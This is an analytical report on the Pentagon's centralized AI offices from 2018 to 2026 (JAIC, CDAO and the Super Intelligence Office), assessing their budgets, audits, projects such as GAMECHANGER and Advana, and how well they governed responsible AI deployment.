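# What the Pentagon's centralized AI offices achieved for responsible deployment

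## The Pentagon's AI offices since 2018 and how to judge them

The United States Department of Defense (DOD) has had a central office for artificial intelligence since June 2018. It began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), became part of the larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022, and has been called the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) since November 2026. CDAO can also mean the officer who leads the office. DOD has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, so both names appear on its documents.

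The office writes the department's AI policy, runs some software of its own, and supports the military services, commands and agencies, which DOD calls components. DOD defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to do work that ordinarily requires human intelligence. This includes models that predict which aircraft will need unusually long maintenance, chatbots for office work, and software that picks out objects in aerial video.

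### Why DOD wanted a center

The department was working on AI long before 2018. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, traces DOD's AI research to the late 1950s. The Navy opened an AI research center in 1981, and in 2017 the department started Project Maven, a team assigned to turn large amounts of data into usable intelligence.

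The case for a new office was about getting the technology into use. The 2018 National Defense Strategy predicted that AI would transform the character of war. DOD's AI strategy of the same year warned that a department slow to adopt AI would leave troops with inferior systems, strain its alliances and lose access to markets, and it pointed to heavy investment by China and Russia. These forecasts came from an institution with a budget to defend, and they support more AI rather than one AI office. The argument for a single office was the strategy's plan to have a center supply shared tools and data once, so that components could develop and experiment on top of them.

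DOD set out the JAIC's job in a memo of June 27, 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center was to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. It was also to run National Mission Initiatives, large efforts on urgent problems that several services shared, such as predicting equipment failures and responding to disasters. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress set a similar goal of developing AI, maturing it, and moving it into operational use.

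### Names, dates and reporting lines

The office has answered to three different officials since then.

| Date | Event | Head of the office reports to |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2018 | DOD sets up the JAIC | Chief Information Officer |
| 2021 | Congress requires the JAIC's director to report to the deputy secretary for two years | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| December 8, 2021 | Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks orders the creation of the CDAO as the JAIC's successor | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
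| February 1, 2022 | The CDAO begins work | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Later in 2022 | The CDAO reaches full operational capability and the JAIC closes | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| August 14, 2025 | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moves the CDAO down a level | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| November 13, 2026 | DOD renames the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office | No change announced |

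Two official accounts of 2021 differ on when the Pentagon's AI office began reporting to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, instead of the Chief Information Officer. The Congressional Research Service dates the change to the creation of the CDAO. But GAO cites the provision of law that had already moved the JAIC's director under the deputy secretary, so the CDAO inherited that reporting line.

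In 2022 the job grew from AI to include data, analytics and digital services. The CDAO's history page lists four organizations behind the merger: the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service (an in-house team of software specialists), the Chief Data Officer, and Advana, the data-analytics program of the department's comptroller. Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* names only the first three, and reports that they had stopped working as independent entities. Even after the merger, an existing law kept the Chief Data Officer reporting through the Chief Information Officer while working in line with the CDAO.

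The CDAO (2025) announced six days later that the 2025 move had taken effect immediately. Critics saw it as a demotion, while the department presented it as a way to speed up delivery.

Most recently, in September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue under the new name (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond human ability. Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new label marks no technical milestone and changes no regulation.

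### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The office's policy role is more centralized than military AI as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 audit of DOD's Responsible AI program, shows this most clearly. The program aims to apply the department's five AI Ethical Principles, in force since February 2020, throughout a system's life.

Under DOD's 2022 plan for the program, the CDAO writes the guidance and policy and provides services such as training. Components carry out the policy and must find the staff and money themselves. The plan divides 64 lines of effort among offices across the department, and one of the first they completed was to name a Responsible AI lead in each component. CDAO officials call the approach federated.

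The scale of DOD's AI use explains some of this. CDAO officials told GAO that DOD had 378 reported AI use cases in February 2026. An office checking whether all of them follow the principles depends largely on what the components report.

This split makes credit and blame hard to assign. If a service fields a targeting aid that nobody tested with operators, the service may have skipped a step that the center clearly required, the center may never have written a usable rule, or the department's leaders may have given the center no power to enforce one. Likewise, a well-run Army program is not the central office's achievement merely because the office had published a guide. Responsibility is clearer for systems the office runs itself, such as the GenAI.mil chatbot service. The balance between the two roles has also shifted. GAO found that by 2021 the JAIC had moved from building its own AI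 tools toward giving other parts of DOD technical services, help with purchasing, and expertise.

### What the office had to spend

The JAIC's budget tripled in two years, from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, according to GAO. The CDAO's budget is harder to trace. The department lists its research budget line by line in an annual exhibit called the R-1, and each edition covers three fiscal years. The two latest, the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), go back only to fiscal 2024, so neither they nor the GAO figures above cover the merger years of 2022 and 2023.

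HigherGov, a commercial database, has copies of the budget papers for the earlier requests. They are titled *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* for both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, and *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* for a related budget line. JADC2, or Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is an effort to share battlefield data among the services and their commanders. HigherGov's fiscal 2025 description names the CDAO as the effort's leader.

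The sums below are in millions of dollars. "Final" is what DOD calls actuals, and a dash means that these documents give no figure.

| Fiscal year | Kind of figure | JAIC budget, then main CDAO research line | JADC2 line | Enterprise Platforms line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Budget | 89.0 | – | – |
| 2020 | Budget | 242.5 | – | – |
| 2021 | Budget | 278.2 | – | – |
| 2024 | Request | 615.2 | – | – |
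| 2024 | Final | 340.9 | 359.1 | – |
| 2025 | Request | 371.8 | 222.9 | – |
| 2025 | Enacted | 383.0 | 301.3 | – |
| 2025 | Final | 330.3 | 413.2 | – |
| 2026 | Request | 9.2 | 297.8 | 402.8 |
| 2026 | Enacted, plus money from the 2025 reconciliation law | 14.1 | 568.6 | 387.2 |
| 2027 | Request | 11.2 | 2,109.9 | 481.8 |

The CDAO column drops almost to zero in fiscal 2026, but this very probably overstates the office's loss. A new line, Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, opened that year at about the size of the one that had collapsed. The most likely explanation is that the office's software money moved to the new line, although the R-1 does not list that line's owner. A similar shift may explain part of the $274 million gap between the request and the final sum in fiscal 2024, when the JADC2 line stood at $359.1 million.

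Two small budget lines also carried the office's name. For fiscal 2024, DOD requested $34.4 million for one and $17.2 million for the other. The first is listed on HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* page with the suffix "MIP", and the second on its *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* page. Both lines end after fiscal 2025.

Another budget line, Alpha-1, grew from $48.5 million in fiscal 2025 to a request of about $1.47 billion for fiscal 2027. According to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, part of it pays for a project in which the CDAO is only a partner, so not all of it should be counted as the office's money. The office's research request for fiscal 2027 is $11 million, $2.6 billion or $4.1 billion, depending on which lines one counts.

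Even the largest of those totals leaves a lot out. The R-1 covers research, development and testing. Salaries, software licenses and other running costs are mostly in the operating accounts, and purchases are in the procurement accounts. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request...* reports a fiscal 2027 procurement request of $4.2 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, an item that had no funding in the previous two years. Components also spend their own money on AI. DOD requested $841 million for AI development in fiscal 2021, about three times the JAIC's budget, and GAO warned that even this was less than the department's full investment.

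None of these figures measures results. An unused prototype can cost as much as one that a unit adopts, and a fast-growing budget shows mainly that somebody senior thought the work was important. Budgets are still useful for checking whether the department kept paying for a system after announcing it.

### Four questions for every case

"Responsible deployment" is too vague to assess without a test. Four questions make it specific enough to check against a particular system's record.

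1. Was the system tested? Test and evaluation means measuring whether a system works, first against its specification and then with real users in realistic conditions. A yes needs results from both stages. A successful demonstration is weaker evidence, since the people who run it usually choose the conditions.

2. Were the ethical principles applied? The department-wide memo that adopted them cannot settle this for any one system. The evidence has to concern the system itself, such as a written assessment, a limit on its use, or a decision to change or stop it.

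3. Was it bought on terms that allow oversight? The government should be able to see how a product performs, test it again when the vendor updates it, and switch suppliers if it disappoints. It also needs to keep records good enough for an auditor to reconstruct what it paid for.

4. Did it reach users who could rely on it? The key step is transition, the handover of a prototype to a unit or program that will use it, pay for it and maintain it. The firmest sign is a program of record, which has its own approved budget line and an accountable manager. Counts of users are weaker, because people can try a tool once, or use it daily without knowing when it fails.

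The fourth question is on the list partly to address the objection that the list rewards caution. A tool that arrives two years late may leave troops worse off than an imperfect one delivered sooner, and a system that passes every review but never reaches anyone has failed.

The department's own measures lean toward speed instead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define "deployment velocity" metrics for its leading projects, with reports at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. GAO notes that the strategy DOD issued that month also calls for metrics of the effect on missions, which would come closer to answering the fourth question. Velocity metrics alone would cover only half of that question, whether a system arrived, and none of the other three.

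### Kinds of evidence

Audits are the strongest evidence on questions of management. For the 2022 report, GAO staff worked from September 2020 to February 2022 under government auditing standards, which require enough evidence to give a reasonable basis for the findings. They read plans, interviewed officials and compared what they found with fixed criteria. They checked nine DOD strategies and plans for ten features that a complete strategy should have. All nine stated their goals, but none fully covered resources or risk. These findings concern planning and do not show whether any model could perform a task such as recognizing a truck.

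Audits are also slow and partly secret. When the public version came out in March 2022, the CDAO was already replacing the center that the auditors had studied. DOD had removed details it considered sensitive from that version, and the department's inventory of AI projects that the auditors reviewed excluded classified work.

Most audits end in recommendations, and the later status of those recommendations is also evidence. The department first states whether it agrees. A recommendation then stays open until the auditor is satisfied that the department has carried it out. Agreement alone is weak evidence of action. DOD accepted all seven recommendations in the 2022 report, but in October 2026 GAO still asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

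A closed recommendation is better evidence of progress than one the department has only agreed to, but it can be closed on the basis of very little. In June 2020 the DOD Inspector General, the department's internal but independent watchdog, recommended that the JAIC adopt a standard definition of AI and set up a process to account accurately for AI projects. For the definition, the Chief Information Officer pointed to a memo issued three months earlier. Officials told GAO that they had closed or resolved these recommendations by July 2021. Eight months later, GAO reported that the project inventory was still incomplete and that DOD had no overall plan for finishing it.

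The Inspector General's evaluations tend to be narrower than GAO's audits. One from January 2022 examined how Project Maven's managers monitored their contracts. Such a report can establish whether officials followed a procedure, but the public does not always see it in full. The June 2020 audit, for example, was marked "for official use only."

Surveys can reveal things that documents miss, such as whether offices work together in practice. GAO surveyed 61 people in 39 organizations about collaboration, and 54 responded, a high rate from a small group. The answers record what officials thought of collaboration between June and October 2021, and operators in the field may have had a different view.

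Official statements are usually reliable on dates and on whether a program exists, but much less so on performance, because the office selects what to announce. On its history page, the CDAO reports a million users of GenAI.mil and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user. It also reports that drone capabilities under its Swarm Forge project went from development to fielded use in 90 days. The page's entries give no error rates or test results, and none describes a program that ended.

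Less evidence of this kind is now available. An organization chart from the CDAO (2025) shows separate units for Responsible AI, governance, and strategy and policy. Vincent reported that by late November 2026 the office's website named only two people, both leaders, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

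Press reports fill some of these gaps. Vincent learned from one anonymous source that the program's director had left and that several other senior posts were empty. A single unnamed source may be wrong or have a grievance, so such claims deserve less confidence than audit findings, but they are often the only evidence about events of the past few months.

### No second Pentagon

Even good evidence about what happened does not show what the central office caused. There is no second Pentagon with the same money, threats and technology but no central office to compare it with. Comparing the department before and after the office was created is a poor substitute because too much else changed. Between 2018 and 2026, AI improved enormously, and private companies began to sell tools that no government office could have built in 2018. The department also changed its leaders, its strategy and the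 office's place in the hierarchy.

A poor record on transition might also reflect the JAIC's assignments as much as the office itself. DOD gave it problems that cut across the services, and a tool meant for all of them can be harder to hand over than one that a single service requested.

Some partial comparisons are still possible. Evaluators can compare Project Maven, which began outside the central office, with programs that started inside it, though Maven's different sponsors and mission limit the comparison. They can also look at the same task before and after the center took it over, or check whether a problem that auditors described under the JAIC persisted under the CDAO. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might order an independent analysis of how different reporting structures affect DOD's ability to field AI safely and quickly. That analysis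 would address where the office should sit, but not whether the department needed one.

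## What the Joint AI Center built: mission projects and a shared platform

The JAIC first tried to build AI tools for the rest of DOD. After a little over two years, it began to focus on giving other offices the means to build their own. GAO puts the center's investment from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2021 at about $610 million, its whole budget for those years. That total covers policy, testing and support as well as products, so it is a poor guide to what any one tool cost.

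### The mission initiatives

The JAIC's first projects were National Mission Initiatives, the cross-service efforts its founding memo had called for. The DOD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) describes two early ones. The humanitarian assistance and disaster relief initiative aimed to help DOD save lives and limit damage. The predictive maintenance initiative aimed to estimate a part's remaining working life so that crews could act before it failed.

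By July 2020 the JAIC had six initiatives, in areas such as logistics, warfighter health, business processes and warfighting. It chose them from joint requirements proposed by its partners in the department, according to GAO.

The public evidence on the JAIC's mission projects is uneven. GAO noted in February 2022 that Google was working with DOD on AI for first responders and on faster, more accurate cancer diagnosis for service members. GAO did not say what part the JAIC played or how well either project worked. This is too little evidence to credit the center with a working disaster or medical tool.

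The JAIC's warfighting work came later and moved slowly. A JAIC official told GAO that the department could not rely on low-performing AI for warfighting, because a faulty model for precision strikes could lead to an attack on a civilian. To address the problem of scattered systems, the JAIC started Project AI Data Accelerator, which was meant to link weapon platforms across the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run military operations, and to support complex decisions in battle. In November 2021 DOD was still evaluating vendors' proposals for the project. A month later the deputy secretary ordered the creation of the office that would replace the JAIC.

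Two other products have a much fuller record: a model that predicted trouble in helicopter engines and a search engine for DOD policy.

### The helicopter engine model

Maintenance was a sensible place to start. DOD was spending $78 billion a year on it and another $150 billion on logistics, and more than a quarter of active-duty troops worked in maintenance, supply or logistics, according to *Mission Ready*, a July 2020 JAIC article. The center chose the H-60 helicopter family, which includes the Black Hawk, because several services fly it.

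The Engine Health Model estimated the probability of a "hot start", in which an engine overheats as it starts up and then needs maintenance. The Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment used the estimates to plan maintenance and to keep suspect engines off critical or remote missions. The regiment flies special operations forces on missions where an engine that will not restart can be a disaster.

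Carnegie Mellon's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021) explains the method. Researchers at the university's Auton Lab trained the model on flight data, including engine pressures, temperatures and speeds, to find combinations that came before a failure. This was difficult because the regiment maintained its engines carefully, so nearly all the records showed healthy engines. A model trained on such data can score well by always predicting that no failure will occur. The researchers worked around the shortage of failures partly by building engine physics into their models.

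Dana Deasy, DOD's Chief Information Officer, presented the Black Hawk maintenance tool as the JAIC's first delivered product, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New AI Center Has Delivered Maintenance Tool For Black Hawks*. By July 2020 the JAIC counted the tool's transition from the university to the regiment as a milestone. The JAIC's project ended that September, and the lab continued the research under the Army's AI task force.

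A unit used the model and a service kept paying for related work, which is more than many prototypes achieve. But the initiative was meant to spread such tools across the several services that share the helicopter fleet, and one regiment is a small part of that fleet. The public accounts also come from the center and the lab that built the model, and neither gives an error rate. Without one, a maintenance crew can't judge how often the model would ground a working helicopter or miss a fault in one sent on a mission.

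It is also unclear how much the JAIC contributed to the result. The Auton Lab had been working on predictive maintenance for military aircraft for ten years, first on the Air Force's F-16 fighters and then on the Navy's Osprey. The JAIC probably helped most by connecting the lab with a new user.

The same initiative, which the JAIC renamed Joint Logistics as its scope grew, produced at least two other tools. AutoFire, a joint effort of Project Maven's office and the Air Force Research Laboratory, predicted the root causes of H-60 engine failures to speed up the work of a quarterly expert panel. By July 2020 the JAIC had identified an Army command as AutoFire's "transition partner", a step short of adoption. Another model used old maintenance records to predict which aircraft would need an unusually long overhaul. Its team demonstrated a first version on February 11, 2021, and GAO reported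 no later milestone when it described the project a year later.

### GAMECHANGER, a search engine for policy

GAMECHANGER reached far more people. Brookings' *GAMECHANGER*, a case study based on interviews with the tool's developers and users, traces the idea to Jacqueline Tame, a DOD employee who had seen counterterrorism planning suffer because nobody could quickly work out which policies applied. Operators in the field had to send questions to distant lawyers who lacked the context, and the answers were slow and often inconclusive.

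Tame wanted a decision aid. An operator would enter the details of a mission, and the software would analyze DOD's policies and report which actions they allowed. In late 2018 Tame took the idea to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, who made it a flagship project. It received between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024.

The first small team of government staff wrote code that found links between policy documents, but security rules kept the team from moving the code off individual computers to a shared network and from using the free, open-source tools it needed. The team concluded that only a private company could finish the software. In early 2020 the consulting firm Booz Allen took over development under its existing contract for Advana, DOD's central data platform. Booz Allen built the software on its own systems, using policy documents that were already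 public, and GAMECHANGER went live inside Advana in May 2020.

By then it had become a different product. Tame had moved to a more senior post at the JAIC in 2019, and without its main champion the team chose to build what it called a "DOD policy Google". The finished tool found policies and mapped the documents each one cited, but it did not compare or summarize policies or judge whether an action complied with them. Brookings concludes that this made the tool useful to more people but less useful to policy specialists, and that no later tool has met the original need either.

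Counts of the tool's users conflict. Brookings describes growth from roughly 20 users to 21,000 between 2022 and 2025, but the JAIC reported in February 2022 that the tool already had more than 7,500 users and held 38,000 documents from 28 official sources. The 20 were probably the people who tried the earliest version in 2020. The growth was still large, and it came mostly by word of mouth, because neither the JAIC nor the CDAO approached the policy offices that had most reason to use the tool.

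Users told Brookings that it saved a great deal of time. One policy manager estimated that it cut a three-hour check of references to ten minutes. Other estimates are less reliable. A member of the development team put the review of a single policy at about 1,400 hours, based on seven hours at each of more than 50 organizations, but those figures give only about 350 hours unless each organization assigns four reviewers.

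In the usage data, the number of documents returned per search fell over time while the number that users opened held fairly steady. Brookings takes this as a sign of more accurate results, but it could also mean that some relevant documents stopped appearing. A test using searches with known answers would settle the question.

On February 1, 2022, the day the CDAO began work, the JAIC handed GAMECHANGER to the comptroller's office, which then ran Advana. The CDAO took responsibility for GAMECHANGER that summer, only a few months later. Because the team had made the code open source, the FBI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could set up their own versions, and DOD adapted it to search contract and budget documents.

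The original GAMECHANGER application, which by then held more than 50,000 documents, closed in 2026. CDAO (2026) announced that policy search would move on June 26 to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service, where all employees could find it. According to another version of the announcement, users would have only a beta version at first, with the full service due later in the summer, so the department was retiring a working tool before its replacement was complete. Brookings had warned that general chatbots were not tuned to the peculiar language of DOD policy and might leave out or misread relevant documents. It is unclear whether the GenAI.mil version keeps GAMECHANGER's tuning.

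### Staff on loan

GAMECHANGER's loss of its champion was one example of the JAIC's wider problem with turnover. The order that created the center said it would need to fill at least 27 positions. According to the DOD Inspector General, the JAIC first filled them with people on loan from other offices for up to six months. Its deputy director told the auditors that constant turnover would make it hard to meet the center's mission, so the JAIC began hiring permanent staff. It spent its early effort on hiring, the mission initiatives and ethical principles, and fell behind on the governance framework that DOD had asked for.

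Brookings describes how this affected one project, GAMECHANGER. Temporary staff worked on it for about eight months before the JAIC hired an experienced technical manager from another agency. Permanent posts did not fully solve the problem, as all the original government team members eventually left the department. One said that software work had done nothing for a career inside DOD because nobody there assessed it.

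### JAIC 2.0

In November 2020, under a plan it called JAIC 2.0, the JAIC shifted its focus from its own products to helping AI offices across the military. As an "enabling force", it would offer them tools, advice and, once Congress gave it the power, its own contracts. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had succeeded Shanahan as director, said the center would now measure its work by those offices' success.

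There was a good argument for the change. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress had set up, reported in March 2021 that the JAIC could not develop and spread AI for every group of users in DOD. It recommended setting strategy centrally and leaving development to the people closest to the problem. A component that builds its own tool owns it from the start, so it needs no handover that could fail. But the effects of advising dozens of offices are hard to trace, so the change made the JAIC's own contribution harder to see.

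FedScoop's *Six months into JAIC 2.0, DOD still needs to move faster* reports that Groen saw more unity of effort across the department, but asked whether the change was enough and answered, "I lay awake at night and say the answer is no." Staff who wanted to write code or work with data still faced separate environments and cloud systems, each with its own permissions.

Later evidence suggests that many offices had only limited collaboration with the center. In GAO's 2021 survey, officials reported 101 working relationships with the JAIC and rated the extent of collaboration in 49 percent of them as "little" or "some," the two lowest of four ratings. There was no earlier round of the survey to compare with, so the results don't show whether collaboration was improving.

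The JAIC also could not require anyone to use what it offered. Officials told GAO that DOD did not plan to make the new tools mandatory because they did not want to stifle the services' existing expertise. They hoped that simple, widely available tools would attract users, so the strategy depended on voluntary use of the center's shared platform.

### The Joint Common Foundation

That platform was the Joint Common Foundation, an online workspace for building AI. The JAIC began developing it in 2019 to supply the shared tools and data that the 2018 AI strategy had called for.

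Anyone with a common access card, the standard DOD identity card, could join. Users got cloud computing, open-source and commercial development tools, shared data sets and a catalog for finding them. Once the JAIC had approved a project, its team also got help packaging, securing and deploying the finished software. The first GAMECHANGER team had lacked these resources when its work stalled.

The first version opened on Amazon's cloud service in March 2021, and a version on Microsoft's followed in May. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, listed helping the JAIC set up the development environments among five achievements of their first year together, according to HSToday. Use was modest in July 2021, when the platform had 100 users and seven projects under development, according to GAO.

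Four months is too short a time to judge a platform, but this one had other problems. It handled only unclassified work, which ruled out much of what a military AI team would want to build, and the JAIC did not expect to add classified work until 2023. Some military services already had their own platforms. Officials blamed delays on COVID-19 and on budget and contracting trouble, including a cloud-computing contract, reportedly worth $10 billion, that DOD canceled in July 2021. They promised a platform roadmap by August 2021, but GAO found in November that it was unfinished.

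GAO therefore recommended in March 2022 that DOD issue a plan with all the requirements and milestones for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. In January 2023, officials told GAO that they had merged key parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana, and they supplied a roadmap covering the move and changes to how new users joined. In a September 2025 memo, the CDAO confirmed that DOD had stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation. The CDAO wrote that DOD had developed other tools for the same needs, and that individual users and programs across the department had tested and adopted them.

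GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented", which is defensible on GAO's terms. It had asked for a plan, DOD produced one, and GAO decided that the roadmap and the replacement tools together met the recommendation's intent. GAO also says in its published explanation that support for the platform had ended. But anyone who looked only at the status would assume that the Joint Common Foundation had succeeded, when DOD had abandoned it.

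This recommendation concerned planning, so closing it could not show that the platform worked or that its replacements are better, though they may well be. The evidence for the replacements was a memo from the office under review, and GAO's summary of the memo doesn't name any tools or give user numbers or test results.

There is a little evidence that the original gap remained. In late 2024 a former member of the GAMECHANGER team told Brookings that "there's no DOD infrastructure to support fully DOD development" of software, and that building even simple applications without a private company would be almost impossible. This is the view of one person who had left the department and may not have known its newest tools, but the interview took place almost two years after officials said they had merged the platform into Advana.

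### From Advana to the War Data Platform

Advana, short for "advancing analytics", outlasted both the JAIC and its platform, although the JAIC did not create it. In 2017 Congress required DOD to develop a central store of its business data, and the comptroller's office built Advana to meet that requirement. It copies data from hundreds of systems, puts it into a common format, and gives analysts tools to search and combine it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its use expanded from finance to subjects such as logistics, personnel and medical care. Advana moved to the CDAO after that office opened.

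By May 2025 Advana held about 65.7 petabytes of data from 437 source systems, according to the DOD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The audit doesn't give a total number of users, but in its response the department said more than 10,000 users could manage data connections.

Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a restructuring on January 9, 2026. He wrote that six years of growth had left Advana with a complex architecture that the department now had to rationalize (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*). Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the old system had many purposes and many tools that may not have served the whole department (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026).

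The order split the program into three teams. The comptroller took back the financial management work, and the CDAO kept the other two teams, one for the War Data Platform and one for the applications that run on it. The CDAO says the new platform's main job is to bring data together and give AI developers standard, secure access to it. The Joint Common Foundation promised similar shared data in 2021, but its open workspace for any employee with an idea is missing from the CDAO's description.

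The practice of borrowing staff also continued. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), the memo that ordered the split, directed the three teams to accept any technical staff the Navy might offer on temporary assignment.

The platform's audits seem to contradict each other because they covered different things. In a SOC-1 examination, an independent auditor checks whether a system's controls are sound enough for other organizations to rely on in their financial statements.

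| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC-1 examination for fiscal 2025 | Advana's controls over financial data | Adverse |
| Inspector General audit, published May 2026 | Advana's connections to 387 non-financial systems | Controls not effective |
| SOC-1 examination, November 17, 2025, to June 30, 2026 | The War Data Platform's controls over financial reporting | Unmodified, or clean |

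An official confirmed the adverse result to DefenseScoop in January 2026 but declined to release the report, which DOD treats as sensitive. The department's fiscal 2025 annual financial report had recently omitted Advana, after discussing it every year since fiscal 2019. The official attributed the omission to a new accounting standard and an effort to be concise.

The Department of War announced the clean opinion in a release that Newsroom America dates to September 3, 2026. The opinion is good evidence that the department fixed its controls over financial data, because outside examiners tested them over more than seven months. It does not address the Inspector General's findings, because the Inspector General's audit deliberately excluded financial systems. A military AI system is most likely to need non-financial data, such as data on logistics, readiness and the movement of forces.

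There the DOD Inspector General found that 78 of the 387 systems had no data sharing agreement, which sets out who is responsible for keeping transferred data accurate and secure. Paperwork for 26 of the 29 users with special privileges did not support their access, and some contractors' forms had expired, one as far back as May 2019. The CDAO checked that financial data arrived complete and in the right form, but it ran no general checks of this kind on non-financial data. Officials said they had not thought the federal security standard applied to every source system. They also blamed staff turnover and shortages, much as the JAIC's deputy director had years before.

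The auditors did not check whether the data was right, and users of the three systems they examined closely had written their own checks. The auditors also found only limited examples of senior leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. This limited use reduces the harm that bad data could have done, but it reflects poorly on a system meant to inform decisions. Leaders do use the data for some important decisions, such as those about munitions and how long it takes to refill stocks.

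The department disputed much of the remedy. The platform already sorts its data into more than 2,000 categories, each with its own access controls, and the department wanted to keep agreements only for unusual cases. The Inspector General replied that the standard had no such exception, and that the CDAO already kept agreements for financial systems. If a control cost too much, however, the CDAO could record that it accepted the risk and warn users that the data might be incomplete. When the audit came out in May 2026, 10 of its 12 recommendations were unresolved, meaning the department had not agreed to a fix that satisfied the auditors.

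A new contractor has taken over running the platform. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that in 2021 Booz Allen won a five-year, $647 million contract to expand Advana. In 2024 DOD proposed to spread up to $15 billion of follow-on work among many companies over ten years, but in July 2025 it disclosed that it had canceled the draft solicitation. In June 2026 Accenture Federal Services won a task order worth up to $821 million over five years.

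An anonymous former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that this repeated the model that had failed before, with many of the same people. At least two former CDAO officials now work for the company. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked on the record why the department still had no integrated data for military operations after contracts worth billions. The Pentagon answered that companies had competed openly for the work, that the first task order would deliver measurable results within six months, and that it would move to fixed prices after the first year.

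Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, gave a more favorable account of the platform in June 2026. Stanley said the office had connected dozens of new data feeds in real time, at commanders' request, during the military campaign Operation Epic Fury. If so, the platform has helped operators in a way the Joint Common Foundation never had a chance to, though the claim comes from the official responsible for it. Stanley also expected the War Data Platform to become a program of record "pretty soon", eight years after Advana began.

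## Who was in charge of what: the charter, the project inventory and the chain of command

A central office can guide other offices only if everyone knows what it has the authority to decide. The CDAO operated for almost three years without a charter, and DOD still has not published the directive meant to define each component's role in AI. Auditors raised the problem in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

### The framework due in March 2020

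The DoD Inspector General's June 2020 audit was originally meant to find gaps in how the department governed, protected and owned its AI data and technology. But the auditors found that DoD had no governance framework to set direction, standards and spending priorities. Without one, the components were developing and coordinating their AI projects themselves. The auditors measured the JAIC's progress toward a framework instead.

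In April 2019 they asked 23 components for lists of their AI projects. They compared the answers with a list from the department's cost-analysis office, which had begun its own count a year earlier, and found that some projects on the older list had ended. They also interviewed officials at the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and two smaller defense organizations.

Any count of the Pentagon's AI projects would be unreliable because officials meant different things by "artificial intelligence". Congress had called for a standard definition by August 2019, but in March 2020 the auditors could find none. The Army's definition covered only systems that learn on their own. The smaller Strategic Capabilities Office defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which could include a lot of ordinary office analysis.

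Even people on the same project disagreed about whether it counted as AI. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager classed a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's own manager said the missiles used predefined flight formations, which was autonomy, not AI. A Navy contractor and a Navy official disagreed in a similar way about an unmanned vehicle. These disagreements matter because a manager who doesn't consider a weapon to be AI has no reason to put it through the checks that apply to AI.

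The JAIC had commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to assess DOD's work on AI. In December 2019, RAND concluded that AI was changing too fast for a definition to help the department count its AI investments or judge its need for talent. The Chief Information Officer, answering the audit for the JAIC, cited RAND's view but also said that DOD's top AI committee had already agreed to use the definition in the 2018 strategy. The Inspector General replied that nobody had told the components about this decision, and left the recommendation unresolved.

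The auditors may have been slightly unfair on that point, because GAO later found that the decision had gone out in a memo of March 4, 2020, to recipients including the service secretaries. But only 24 percent of the officials GAO surveyed in 2021 said they used the strategy's definition, while 50 percent used a newer one that Congress had written into law.

JAIC officials blamed their slow progress on a lack of authority. They said they could not coordinate AI work across DOD before October 2019, so they had put other tasks first. In August 2018 Congress had told DOD to name a senior official to coordinate AI, but the deputy secretary did not give the JAIC's director that role until October 2, 2019. The October order also set a March 2020 deadline for a formal AI policy, a division of responsibilities and a governance structure, and the JAIC missed it.

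This defense is good for the 15 months before the appointment, when other offices could have ignored the center, but weaker for the five months after. The deputy secretary had also asked the JAIC itself for a framework, and the center did not need power over anyone else to write a draft. The public copy of the audit blacks out the new date that the JAIC proposed. GAO's list of DOD strategies includes a governance plan that set up the committees to oversee AI. The plan is dated May 2020, two months after the deadline.

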